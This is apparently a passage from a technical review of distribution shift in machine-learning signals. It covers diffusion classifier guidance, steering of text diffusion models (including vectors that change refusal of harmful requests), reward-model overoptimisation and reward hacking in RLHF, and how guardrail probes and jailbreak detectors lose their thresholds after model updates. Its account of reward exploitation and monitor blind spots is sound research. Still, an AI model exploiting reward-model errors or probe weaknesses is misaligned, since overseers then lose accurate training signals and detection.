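These figures come from Llama-3.2-1B, with standard errors between 0.15 and 0.19. The advantage of training on beginnings looked large on GPT-2 but was only 0.10 here. Scoring by the best continuation did about as well as fine-tuning the language model by reinforcement learning, which also reached 2.05. The scoring method was faster because the new reward model scores every possible next token in a single pass.

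The best-continuation method's training target is a maximum over the whole vocabulary, but most of those tokens never followed that draft in the data. If one of their untrained scores is too high, the maximum will select it. Rashid and colleagues prove that their method ranks the opening of the best answer at least as high as any other opening, but only in the limit of infinite training data, where this problem disappears.

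### How diffusion models make images

An image diffusion model learns to undo noise. During training, a picture x₀ is mixed with random noise ε to give

xₜ = √āₜ x₀ + √(1 − āₜ) ε

where āₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The model gets the noisy picture and the step number t, and learns to predict ε. To make a new picture, the developer starts from pure noise, uses the model to estimate the noise in it, removes a little and repeats this for several hundred steps.

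Such a model produces pictures of whatever kind it was trained on. To get a particular kind, such as a baseball, the developer can add a classifier. By Bayes' rule, the direction that makes a noisy picture more probable as a baseball is a sum of two parts:

∇ log p(xₜ | baseball) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(baseball | xₜ)

The diffusion model supplies the first part. The second part is the classifier's gradient, the change to the pixels that most quickly raises the classifier's log probability of "baseball". Classifier guidance adds this gradient, multiplied by a strength s and the step's noise variance, to each denoising step.

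Steering noisy samples with a classifier is harder than probing or reward scoring because it relies on the classifier's gradient as well as its output. A classifier could label a noisy picture correctly and still have a gradient that doesn't point in a useful direction.

### A clean-image classifier on noisy images

*GradCheck* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) tested a classifier on noise it was not trained on, using a new dataset of pictures that each show one of four sports balls on a white background. A classifier trained on clean pictures identified 99.2% of clean pictures correctly but only 26.65% of noisy ones, where guessing would give 25%. A classifier of the same design trained on noisy pictures identified 64.1% of noisy pictures and over 99% of clean ones. Roughly the noisiest third of the noisy pictures have no visible structure. If the second classifier can only guess on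 those, it gets about 84% of the other noisy pictures right.

A classifier trained on clean images loses accuracy early in the noising process. In *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on clean photographs of faces to predict the label "female". Its accuracy fell to chance before a quarter of the noise steps. On their noise schedule, the image still has a weight of about 0.88 at that point, and the noise has a weight of 0.48. A classifier trained on noisy images can still use the information that remains, so the failure at moderate noise is mainly due to covariate shift.

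The gradients also fail. In the sports-ball experiment, the clean classifier's guidance at one denoising step was almost perpendicular to its guidance at the step before, as random directions would be. The noise-trained classifier's guidance kept a fairly constant direction.

### Training on noise or predicting the clean image

The most direct remedy is to train the classifier on noisy images. This works, but it ties the classifier to one noise schedule, and the developer has to repeat the training for each new property or type of diffusion model.

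Another option is to leave the classifier alone and change what it receives. The diffusion model's noise estimate, ε̂, can be used to predict the finished picture in one jump:

x̂₀ = ( xₜ − √(1 − āₜ) ε̂ ) / √āₜ

The classifier then scores x̂₀ instead of xₜ. Computing the gradient with respect to xₜ requires backpropagating through the diffusion model at every step, which takes much more memory and time.

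The 2024 experiments also used Adam, a neural-network training rule that averages recent gradients and rescales them, to try to steady the gradients. The table shows the share of 64 generated pictures that the guiding classifier assigned to the target class, and the FID, a measure of distance from real pictures of that class (lower is better).

| Classifier | Remedy | Target class | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
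| Trained on noisy pictures | none | 96.88% | 26.6 |
| Trained on noisy pictures | predicted clean picture | 81.25% | 38.1 |
| Trained on clean pictures | none | 15.63% | 126.5 |
| Trained on clean pictures | Adam | 15.63% | 127.5 |
| Trained on clean pictures | predicted clean picture | 39.06% | 103.3 |
| Trained on clean pictures | both | 85.94% | 24.3 |

The clean classifier needed both Adam and a prediction of the clean picture. With Adam alone, the guidance direction was steadier but useless. Predicting the clean picture alone made the guidance steadier and more meaningful, but most of the generated pictures still missed the target class.

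The noise-trained classifier did worse when given a prediction of the clean picture, even though it is accurate on clean pictures. I think this is because a predicted picture is a third kind of input, neither clean nor noisy. *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2023) explains that a one-step prediction is an average of all the pictures that could have produced the noisy one. Early in generation, many different pictures could have produced it, so the average is blurred.

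Sastry and colleagues train classifiers on such pictures, which they make by adding noise to each training example and removing it in one step. The classifier is therefore fit on the same kind of picture that the predicted-picture method gives it. The approach also runs into the limits of relabelling, because after heavy noise some pictures of a dog came back looking like buildings but kept the label "dog". Those pictures are also visibly poor, so the classifier can learn to be less confident about poor pictures. Accuracy on clean photographs barely changed (from 76.15% to 75.95% for one standard network), and on badly corrupted ones it rose from 17.87% to 20.87%. They also report better guided image generation.

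The 2025 method keeps the predicted picture but replaces Adam with a simple moving average of the gradients:

mₜ = 0.99 mₜ₊₁ + 0.01 gₜ

Here gₜ is the new gradient, and the steps count down towards the finished picture. The average starts at zero, so guidance builds up slowly. After 10 steps the weights on all the gradients so far add up to about 10%, and after 100 steps they add up to 63%. A slow start is appropriate because the earliest predictions are the least reliable.

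On the small face pictures, guidance from the clean classifier with this method produced pictures that matched real ones of the target class more closely than the noise-trained classifier's best results. Without any remedy, the clean classifier pushed the process so far off course that it produced no usable pictures. On sports balls, the share of pictures in the target class rose from 29.63% without guidance to 91.05%. The method also worked on an existing diffusion model for larger face pictures, where the share exceeded 99%.

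These percentages should be read with some caution because the classifier that guided the pictures also graded them. A gradient can raise a classifier's score through changes that a person would not count as the target, and Vaeth and colleagues note that some male faces were only slightly altered towards what the classifier labels female. The distance to real pictures of the target class is a better check, and it fell in all three datasets. The best strength ranged from 10 to 150 between datasets, so a developer has to tune it for each one.

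Similar options exist for text. A developer can train a reward model on unfinished drafts, which corresponds to training a classifier on noisy pictures, or complete a draft before scoring it, which corresponds to predicting the clean picture. Completing the draft has the advantage of producing a real finished answer, while a predicted picture may be blurry. But a draft can be completed in many ways, so the developer has to average the scores of several completions, each of which takes a full run of the language model.

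### Steering text diffusion models

Some language models also work by diffusion. A masked diffusion language model starts with the prompt followed by a row of masks, which are placeholders for missing tokens. At each denoising step, it predicts all the missing tokens at once and fills some of them in. Its attention runs in both directions, so the hidden state at a given word depends on the tokens before and after it, and changes whenever the model fills in a mask anywhere in the text.

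A steering vector computed from complete text might not work on text that is 90% masks. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) reports a case where one did. The researchers ran two contrasting sets of prompts through three models, with no response attached and nothing masked, and took the difference between each model's mean activations on the two sets. They applied this one direction at every layer, token and denoising step. In their case study, this strongly changed the models' refusal of harmful requests.

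The early steps mattered most, when the response was still mostly masks and so least like the text the vector came from. This may be because the prompt is never masked. During generation, the states at the prompt's tokens should stay fairly close to those the vector was fit on, and refusal depends mainly on what the prompt asks for. If so, the result may not extend to properties of the response, such as its tone.

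Attention in both directions also changes where a developer can extract a vector. In a left-to-right model, the formatting tokens before the user's request cannot carry information about it. In the diffusion models, vectors from some of those tokens worked nearly as well as vectors from after the request. Shnaidman and colleagues also found that a vector from English prompts worked in Chinese and the reverse, in a model trained on both. A vector from a diffusion model did not work reliably in Llama 3, a left-to-right model of about the same size. This is unsurprising, since separately trained models need not represent the same thing with the same direction.

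### When to intervene

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) studied the topic, sentiment and style of responses. They found that hidden states shift with the share of masked tokens, so they collected states at many masking rates. They used these states to train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of thousands. To steer, they changed the 20 features that best separated, for example, positive reviews from negative ones.

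They also tracked when each property forms. In MDLM, a small model that runs for 1,024 steps, the features for topic reached half their growth by step 22 and those for sentiment by step 232. In the 7-billion-parameter DREAM, which its developers built from a left-to-right model, all three properties formed in the last quarter of the process. Early steps mattered most for refusal, but these results show that this is not a general rule.

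This suggests concentrating the push on the steps where the property is forming. Zhou and colleagues justify this with a small optimisation problem. Let αₜ be the strength at step t, sₜ the effect per unit of strength and cₜ the damage to quality, which they assume grows with the square of the strength. The total effect is Σ αₜsₜ and the total damage is ½ Σ cₜαₜ². The least damaging way to reach a given effect is to make αₜ proportional to sₜ/cₜ. Compared with equal strength throughout, this reduces the damage by a factor of

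ρ² = ( Σ sₜ²/cₜ ) ( Σ cₜ ) / ( Σ sₜ )²

In MDLM, 71% of the growth in topic features occurs in the first of eight equal blocks of steps. ρ² is about 4.1 if the effect of steering follows the same pattern, the remaining 29% is spread evenly over the other seven blocks, and every block is equally fragile. The same change of topic would then reduce quality by about a quarter as much. If the growth were spread evenly over all eight blocks, ρ² would be 1 and timing would make no difference.

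No one can observe sₜ and cₜ directly, so Zhou and colleagues set the steering strength in each block in proportion to how much the features grow there. The table compares this schedule with steering the same features at a constant strength, and with an ordinary difference-of-means vector. Each cell gives a classifier's average confidence that the text has the intended property, then a language model's rating of the text's fluency from 1 to 5.

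| Model | No steering | Difference of means | Features, constant | Features, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2%, 2.32 | 69.9%, 1.34 | 89.5%, 2.06 | 89.1%, 2.15 |
| SEDD | 33.4%, 2.23 | 97.1%, 2.12 | 97.7%, 2.00 | 89.1%, 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 35.1%, 3.56 | 52.8%, 3.41 | 95.0%, 2.56 | 84.8%, 2.97 |
| DREAM | 30.8%, 3.75 | 95.5%, 2.96 | 99.5%, 2.05 | 98.8%, 2.21 |

Timing the steering improved fluency in all four models, though it also weakened the steering effect on SEDD and LLaDA. In a fairer comparison, at equal confidence, the timed schedule gave better quality 82.2% of the time. At equal quality, it gave higher confidence in only 46.7% of comparisons. The two figures are compatible if confidence had often reached its maximum under both schedules, so that neither could score higher. On DREAM, timing made fluency worse when the developers steered several properties at once (1.34 against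 1.69), perhaps because everything in that model forms in the same few steps.

The plain vector worked well on SEDD, did little on LLaDA and badly damaged MDLM's text. On DREAM, it gave nearly as much control as the features did, and the text was clearly more fluent. The comparison doesn't show how much fitting the features at many masking rates helped, because they differ from the plain vector in several other ways.

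### How far clean-state vectors carry over

The failures of image classifiers on noisy images are a poor guide to how steering vectors will behave in text diffusion models. An image classifier trained on clean pictures is a separate network from the diffusion model, and it was never trained to treat noisy and clean pictures alike. A masked language model is trained on partly masked text throughout. It has to infer the topic of the hidden text from a few visible words, so it may well represent properties such as topic similarly at different masking rates. Masking also leaves the visible words intact, while image noise alters every pixel.

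That gives some reason to expect partial transfer, and the evidence is consistent with this. The vectors from clean prompts worked for refusal, but masking shifts the hidden states, and plain vectors for properties of the response were unreliable. Similarly, the existing part of a half-written answer is ordinary text, and reward models' scores on it are informative but far from exact.

A developer with a text diffusion model can test how much masking matters by masking the same example texts at several rates, such as 0%, 50% and 90%, and extracting a steering vector at each. The developer can then scale the vectors to the same length and apply each one separately in the early, middle and late denoising steps. If the vector from unmasked text works as well in the early steps as the one from heavily masked text, nothing more elaborate is needed. If it only works in the late steps, the direction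 needed for steering probably changes with masking, and applying the same vector on a different schedule won't fix that.

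## Keeping a reward model accurate while the policy changes

A reward model that scores only finished answers avoids the problems of scoring unfinished ones, but training a policy against it creates another mismatch. Developers usually fit the reward model on comparisons between the starting policy's answers. As they then train the policy to earn higher scores, its answers become less like those in the comparisons.

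Training also pushes the policy towards any kind of poor answer that the reward model scores too highly. When this happens, the average score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

The usual safeguard is a penalty on policy change. For each answer y to a prompt x, the policy earns

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

where π is the current policy, π_ref is a reference policy, normally the starting one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the log ratio over the policy's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. At 10 nats, the policy is typically about 22,000 times as likely to write its answers as the reference was.

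### Why more comparisons from the old policy do not help

Ackermann and colleagues explain overoptimisation as covariate shift combined with a reward model that cannot represent the judges' true preferences. Let L_old(θ) be the average loss of a reward model with parameters θ on comparisons between the old policy's answers, and L_new(θ) the same for the new policy. Let θ_old and θ_new be the parameters that minimise each loss. Then, by definition,

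L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new)

Ordinary training approaches the loss of θ_old as the number of comparisons from the old policy grows. If the reward model could represent the true preferences, one set of parameters would be best for both policies. Otherwise the best parameters generally differ, and more data from the old policy only brings the reward model closer to the parameters that are best for that policy.

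Suppose a reward model scores a summary by its length multiplied by a single number θ. Judges prefer the longer of two short summaries but the shorter of two long ones. Of 1,000 comparisons from the old policy, 990 are between short summaries and 10 are between long ones, and the difference in length is always the same. The best fit gives the longer summary a 99% chance of winning, so θ is positive. The policy then learns to write longer summaries, until 99% of its pairs are between long ones. The reward model now ranks 99% of pairs wrongly, even though the average score it gives has risen. A million more comparisons in the old proportions would give the same θ.

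### Reweighting the old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues propose to retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, with an importance weight on each:

loss = (1/N) Σ w × ( −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) )

w = π_new(chosen | x) π_new(rejected | x) / ( π_old(chosen | x) π_old(rejected | x) )

The judges' preferences cancel out of the ratio because the same judges would give the same answers the same labels, whichever policy wrote them. The developer can compute the probability of any text under both policies, so no new answers or labels are needed. A language model gives every text some probability, so the overlap condition formally holds, but a finite dataset may still contain nothing like what the new policy writes.

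In the length example, a long pair gets a weight of 0.99/0.01, or 99, and a short pair gets 0.01. The weighted fit gives the longer summary a 1% chance of winning, which is right for the new policy. But the effective sample size is only about 10, because almost all the weight falls on the ten long pairs.

Ackermann and colleagues' error bound shows the same cost. With probability at least 1 − δ, the retrained reward model's loss on the new policy's answers exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

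4W R + W C √( (2/N) ln(2/δ) )

Here W is the largest weight, C is the largest loss that one comparison can have, and R measures how flexible the reward model is and shrinks as N grows. Both terms are proportional to W. The language-model experiments used 278,496 comparisons, so at 95% confidence the second term is about 0.005WC. Once W exceeds about 194, this term alone is larger than C, so the bound is useless. A policy reaches that point if it becomes 14 times as likely to write each answer in some pair. For answers of 50 tokens, the probability of each token only has to rise by about 5% on average.

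In a small test, reweighting worked without any modification. The policy chose points on a plane, and the reward model was a tiny network with four hidden units. With the standard method, the true reward rose and then fell. With reweighting, the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds.

### Results on language models

Retraining after every policy update would take too many resources, so Ackermann and colleagues retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. At the same time, they reset the penalty's reference to the current policy, and reset the optimiser and the helper network that predicts rewards during training. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges, both to label the comparisons and to measure the win rate, the share of prompts on which it scored the policy's answer above a reference answer.

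| Model and task | Standard method | Three rounds of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.7 points, and the other rows are single runs. Summaries also improved, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the results.

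An ablation on Pythia 1B, with one run per version, separates some of the changes:

| Version | Reward model | Reference for the penalty | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | original | starting policy | 59.6% |
| Optimiser and helper network reset | original | starting policy | 60.0% |
| New reference only | original | updated each round | 67.5% |
| Full method | retrained each round | updated each round | 71.7% |

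The new reference alone, with the original reward model, accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. The other 4.2 points could come from the weights, from retraining itself, from combining the resets with the new reference, or from chance.

### How much can the weights explain?

Full importance weights vary widely, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also replaced the old policy in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old policy and 10% new, which caps the ratio at 10 before it is raised to that power. No weight in the main experiments can therefore exceed 1.0023.

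Weights can fall a little further below 1 than they can rise above it. If the new policy is e⁵⁰ times less likely to write each of the two answers in a pair, the pair's flattened weight is about 0.90. Even if the weights were spread over the whole range from 0.90 to 1.0023, the effective sample size would be at least 99.7% of the actual sample size, and the weighted loss for any given reward model would differ from the ordinary loss by at most about 10%.

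In the length example, flattening turns the weights of 99 and 0.01 into 1.005 and 0.995. The fit then gives the longer summary a 98.99% chance of winning instead of 99.00%. The sign of θ would reverse only if the exponent exceeded 0.5.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the flattened weight is roughly the geometric mean of the per-token ratios. In their chat experiments, a pair of answers contains 212 tokens, so a geometric mean over the pair would use an exponent of 1/212, or about 0.005, which is almost five times the exponent they used.

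They also tried larger exponents. With two rounds of training and no mixture in the denominator, the win rates were:

| Exponent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 74.3% |
| 0.003 | 70.0% |
| 0.01 | 74.3% |
| 0.03 | 72.2% |

The win rates show no trend as the exponent rises thirtyfold. The drop at 0.003 is probably noise, since the win rates were higher at both neighbouring exponents. This drop is as large as the 4.2 points that the ablation left unexplained.

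The weights probably contribute very little to the reported gain. Retraining may contribute more, because a newly trained reward model can have different errors, and the policy then loses the benefit of exploiting the old ones. A run that resets the reference and retrains the reward model every round but gives all comparisons equal weight would settle this, but none is reported. Such a run would be practical, since the full method took about 11 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 9 for the standard one.

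The language-model results are weak evidence that importance weighting keeps a reward model accurate. Their problems don't undermine the derivation or the small test, because both use exact weights.

### The penalty on policy change

A follow-up paper, *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), supports the view that the new reference matters most. Its experiments reset the reference without retraining the reward model. On summaries, with a different training algorithm, the win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, by 8 points for Pythia 2.8B and by 16 points for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but fell by half a point for Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

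In theory, resetting the reference has the same effect on the best policy as weakening the penalty. The best policy under a penalty of strength β is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). If each round uses the previous round's best policy as its reference, the result after i rounds is proportional to π_start exp(ir/β), which is also the optimum of a single run with a penalty of β/i. In practice, no single penalty strength matched the resets, so the path that training takes must matter too.

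Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues think that the resets lead the policy to answers that the reward model ranks more accurately. To test this, they labelled pairs of the policy's current answers with the larger reward model and measured the training reward model's loss on them. Within each round, the loss fell after the reward had levelled off. The training reward model had not changed, so the policy must have moved towards answers that this model ranks more accurately. The size of the policy's gradient fell at the same time, which would fit a move away from narrow peaks in the score, where a small change in the policy lowers the reward a lot. Such peaks are often errors in the score if small changes to an answer rarely change its true quality much.

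They then penalised the size of the gradient directly and dropped the KL penalty. The table shows win rates on chat prompts, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano:

| Qwen 2.5 model | No penalty | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Resets did worse than a fixed reference on two of the three models, so they don't reliably improve on it. The gradient penalty did best on all three, but its developers acknowledge that it could also steer training towards broad regions where the reward model is wrong.

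A tighter KL penalty limits the mismatch by keeping the policy near the answers the reward model was fit on, but it also limits how much the policy can learn. In the 2025 summary experiments, a penalty slightly looser than the default (β = 0.03 instead of 0.05) gave better results. It makes sense to tune β on labelled samples of the policy's answers, since choosing it by reward score would select the loosest setting.

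### New labels on current answers

The most direct remedy is to have judges compare the policy's latest answers and refit the reward model on those comparisons. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy, using a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of the judges. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policy could drift far.

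In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it no longer collapsed at that distance, though some overoptimisation remained. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds.

Pooling the labels from every round worked best, probably because it provided more data, since a mixed sample of fixed size did only slightly better than the latest labels alone. But a reward model fit on only the latest labels, with no more data than in the first round, also prevented the collapse, so labels on more recent answers seem to help even without more data.

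New labels do not reliably repair a policy that has already learned to exploit the reward model. Wolf and colleagues got their best results when they restarted each round from the original policy. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. A developer who plans to collect new labels should therefore keep the original policy and retrain from it.

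### Adapting the reward model without labels

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, propose DIAL, a method for cases where the developer has labelled comparisons from one source but only unlabelled answers from the target. A second output, the critic, learns to score the two sets as far apart as possible on average, with a limit on how steeply its score can change. The gap between the average scores estimates the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of internal states into the other. The rest of the network learns to shrink this distance while still ranking the labelled comparisons correctly.

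Wu and Choudhury adapted the reward model to the policy's latest answers after each pass of training. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 227 prompts that test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. Over three runs, the policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. However, the adapted reward model also received extra training on the original comparisons, and no control run had that training without the critic. As with the reweighting experiments, it is therefore unclear whether the critic or the extra training helped.

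The theoretical case for DIAL also has a gap. Wu and Choudhury prove that the error on the target is at most the error on the source plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of texts. But DIAL reduces the distance between the internal states those texts produce, and that distance can fall to zero while the texts remain as different as before. In their example, a reward model learns to pick a vegetable out of a list of fruit. If the target task is to pick the fruit out of a list of vegetables, the network can align the two sets of states and still score the items that are not fruit higher.

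Successful training could make this worse. The labelled set contains equal numbers of chosen and rejected answers, while an improved policy may write mostly good ones. Matching the two sets would then move the states of some good answers towards those of rejected ones, much as recentring can erase a probe's signal. DIAL is easier to justify when the share of good answers stays about the same. This was the case in Wu and Choudhury's tests on translated comments, where DIAL raised average accuracy from 0.621 to 0.661.

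*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) instead fits the reward model to the worst-case weighting within a set distance of the original data. They designed this method for new kinds of prompts, not for a changing policy.

### A reward that stayed calibrated

Some rewards remain accurate during training without any of these repairs. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems with a reward from a judge of about 26 billion parameters. The judge reads a problem and an answer, without the reference solution, and gives a probability p that the final answer is correct. The reward is

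σ( a log( p / (1 − p) ) + b )

The researchers set a and b once, using 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, and then froze them.

Over 100 training steps, the policy wrote 25,600 answers. The average gap between the reward and the share of correct answers among those with similar rewards (the calibration error) was 0.074. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to inflate it. Accuracy on a held-out test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the rewards came from the answer key and 72.8% when they were random.

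Several features of this setting may explain the result:

- **The question has a fixed answer.** Whether a final answer is correct does not depend on how the policy writes, so the right label for a given answer stays the same.
- **The judge is about 15 times the size of the policy.** A small policy may struggle to find errors in a much stronger judge.
- **Training was short.** One hundred steps with a small learning rate and a weak KL penalty left little time for drift.
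- **The calibration data came from other models.** The reward had to work on an unfamiliar writer from the first step, and later changes in that writer may have been small by comparison.

Calibration is probably not what prevented exploitation. A second judge, with the same model but an ordinary way of reading out its answer, had nearly twice the calibration error (0.141). But its average reward also stayed 0.09 to 0.13 below the true accuracy, and the policy it trained reached 75.5%.

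Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues got a contrasting result with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the correct answers to easier maths problems. Without a KL penalty, a policy of the same size learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. With the penalty, its accuracy rose to 55.5% instead. The size of the judge, the KL penalty or both seem important, but the two judges also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

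The large judge was less well calibrated on harder problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy usually failed, the average judged probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Label shift, a change in the share of correct answers, could explain much of this gap. In the calibration data, 36% of answers were correct. If nothing else changes, an answer with a 0.5 probability of being correct in that data has only a 0.27 probability when 17% are correct. Label shift could also explain the cautious rewards in the main run, where the policy was right much more than 36% of the time. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the judge also ranked answers less accurately on the hard problems, with an AUROC of 0.89 instead of 0.956.

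Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about 100 labelled hard answers. They have not tried this on hard maths. On computer code, where the judge was also overconfident, 100 labels cut the calibration error from 0.142 to 0.090. Recalibration changes only a and b, so it can correct overconfidence but not the judge's ranking of the answers.

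## Testing transfer before relying on a signal

A hundred labelled answers were enough to improve that judge's calibration on code. A few hundred labelled cases can also show whether a probe, steering vector or reward model works on new states at all, if the developer runs the tests in a sensible order:

1. Freeze everything that affects the result. For a probe, that means the weights, layer, rescaling statistics, aggregation rule and threshold. For a steering vector, it means the vector, its strength and the tokens that receive it. For a reward model, it means the weights and any pass mark.
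2. Write down the highest acceptable miss rate and false-alarm rate before seeing any results.
3. Test on new examples of the original kind, to get a baseline.
4. Change one row of the written comparison between fit and use states, such as length or authorship, and test again. Repeat this for every row that differs.
5. Combine the changes that will occur together in use.
6. Report ranking, errors at the frozen threshold and causal effect separately. For a reward model, the causal test is a short training run, with independent judges comparing the new policy's outputs with the old one's.

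### One change at a time, then several

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tested frozen probes on single changes and then on pairs of changes. Each prompt matched eight nouns with eight actions, added some distracting text, and asked which action went with one of the nouns. A probe read the answer from the hidden state, and a mismatch with the model's answer served as a warning that the model was wrong.

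The table shows how much better this warning ranked wrong answers than the model's own confidence did, as a difference in AUROC. The middle column averages six models, and the last shows the weakest of them.

| What changed | Average | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.120 | +0.018 |
| Words | +0.110 | +0.039 |
| Distracting text | +0.104 | +0.032 |
| Amount of distraction | +0.086 | +0.085 |
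| Words and text | +0.074 | −0.081 |
| Amount and text | +0.073 | −0.149 |

The mean advantage over the three single changes was 0.100, and it was positive for every model. With two changes at once, it stayed positive for five of the six. The exception was OLMoE, which had the smallest advantage with no change. Its advantage was larger under each single change, so testing the changes separately did not reveal the problem.

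The changes may have damaged the model's confidence as well as the probe, so a steady lead in these figures doesn't show that the probe's own AUROC held steady. A developer should report the probe's AUROC alongside its lead over a baseline.

Mahato and Ren (2026) found a larger drop in robot control. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, they studied a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They covered part of the image with a black rectangle, which cut the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%, and fit a probe to recognise the steps just before a failure. The probe's AUROC was 0.972 on failed runs with the rectangle, but the same probe scored 0.689 when they instead shifted the image to imitate a jittering camera.

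The 0.972 is probably too high for new runs, because the test runs had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the fit runs, and some may have been near-copies of them. The fall to 0.689 could reflect both the new kind of image damage and the loss of those near-copies. Testing the probe with the rectangle and new starting positions would separate the two effects.

Mahato and Ren also tried three layers, with AUROCs of 0.952, 0.801 and 0.972. They reported all three because they had not chosen a layer in advance, and picking the best one on the test data would have inflated the result. In a further test, a colour change caused no failures in 100 runs, so there was nothing to detect. A test of a warning signal needs conditions that produce both failures and successes.

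### Ranking can survive when the threshold does not

Developers may change the model version without thinking of the probe. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) fit probes for harmful prompts on one version of a model and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then applied the same probe and threshold to a later version, in 18 comparisons.

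| Update | False-alarm rate | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to instruction-tuned | rose from 1.01% to 15.12% | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | fell to about a twentieth of its old value | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. Shire and Kim also tested probes at other layers. Across all the tested layers in the first of their two groups of comparisons, a check based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the cases where the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved. A check based on the mean and spread of the scores on stored harmless prompts flagged 91.8% of them and correctly passed 89.8% of the cases without such a change.

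The study also shows why changing one thing at a time helps. The threshold failed in eight of the first nine comparisons but only three of the other nine. The two groups differed in the kind of update, the prompt format and the data, so the cause is unclear.

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, scored by the updated model, brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. This worked well partly because the stored prompts came from the same datasets as the test prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues instead set thresholds for 5% false alarms on curated instructions and applied them to prompts from real users. Across four models, a linear probe flagged 12–20% of harmless prompts in one collection and 15–26% in another.

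Setting the thresholds on real prompts instead lowered the false-alarm rate to about 5% or less, but it also lowered the share of attacks caught. Averaged over 12 types of attack, that share fell from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. The earlier detection rates had depended on flagging far more harmless prompts than intended.

Averages can hide a type of attack that almost always gets through. Another detector on Llama-2 had an AUROC of 0.942 on one type of attack, but it caught only 11.4% of those attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Developers should therefore report misses for each type of attack and check how they change when the threshold moves slightly.

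### Why the threshold should not come from the test data

A test of transfer should use the threshold chosen before the test, not one set on the test distribution. If a developer resets the threshold so that 1% of the harmless test cases exceed it, the false-alarm rate will be 1% however much the scores have shifted, and the test can't show whether the old threshold would have failed. In deployment, the threshold should still suit the traffic it will meet.

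The test should therefore use the threshold that was in place before the change. If that threshold fails, the developer can reset it on harmless examples from the new setting. The result is a new signal, which needs its own test on different examples, preferably from a later period or from other users, because traffic will keep changing.

Mahato and Ren set their threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from ordinary runs with normal images, then counted warnings on those same runs. Even on this favourable data, their best probe raised 3.32 separate warnings per run. Some of these warnings may have been right, because the robot failed in 43 of 100 ordinary runs when no monitor was intervening. But anyone who had seen only the AUROC of 0.972 would have expected far fewer warnings.

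### Reading a transfer table

A transfer table shows what happens when a developer fits a probe on each of several datasets and tests it on all of them. The AUROCs below are invented:

| Fit on | Tested on short prompts | Tested on long documents | Tested on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Long documents | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Conversations | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
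| All three | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

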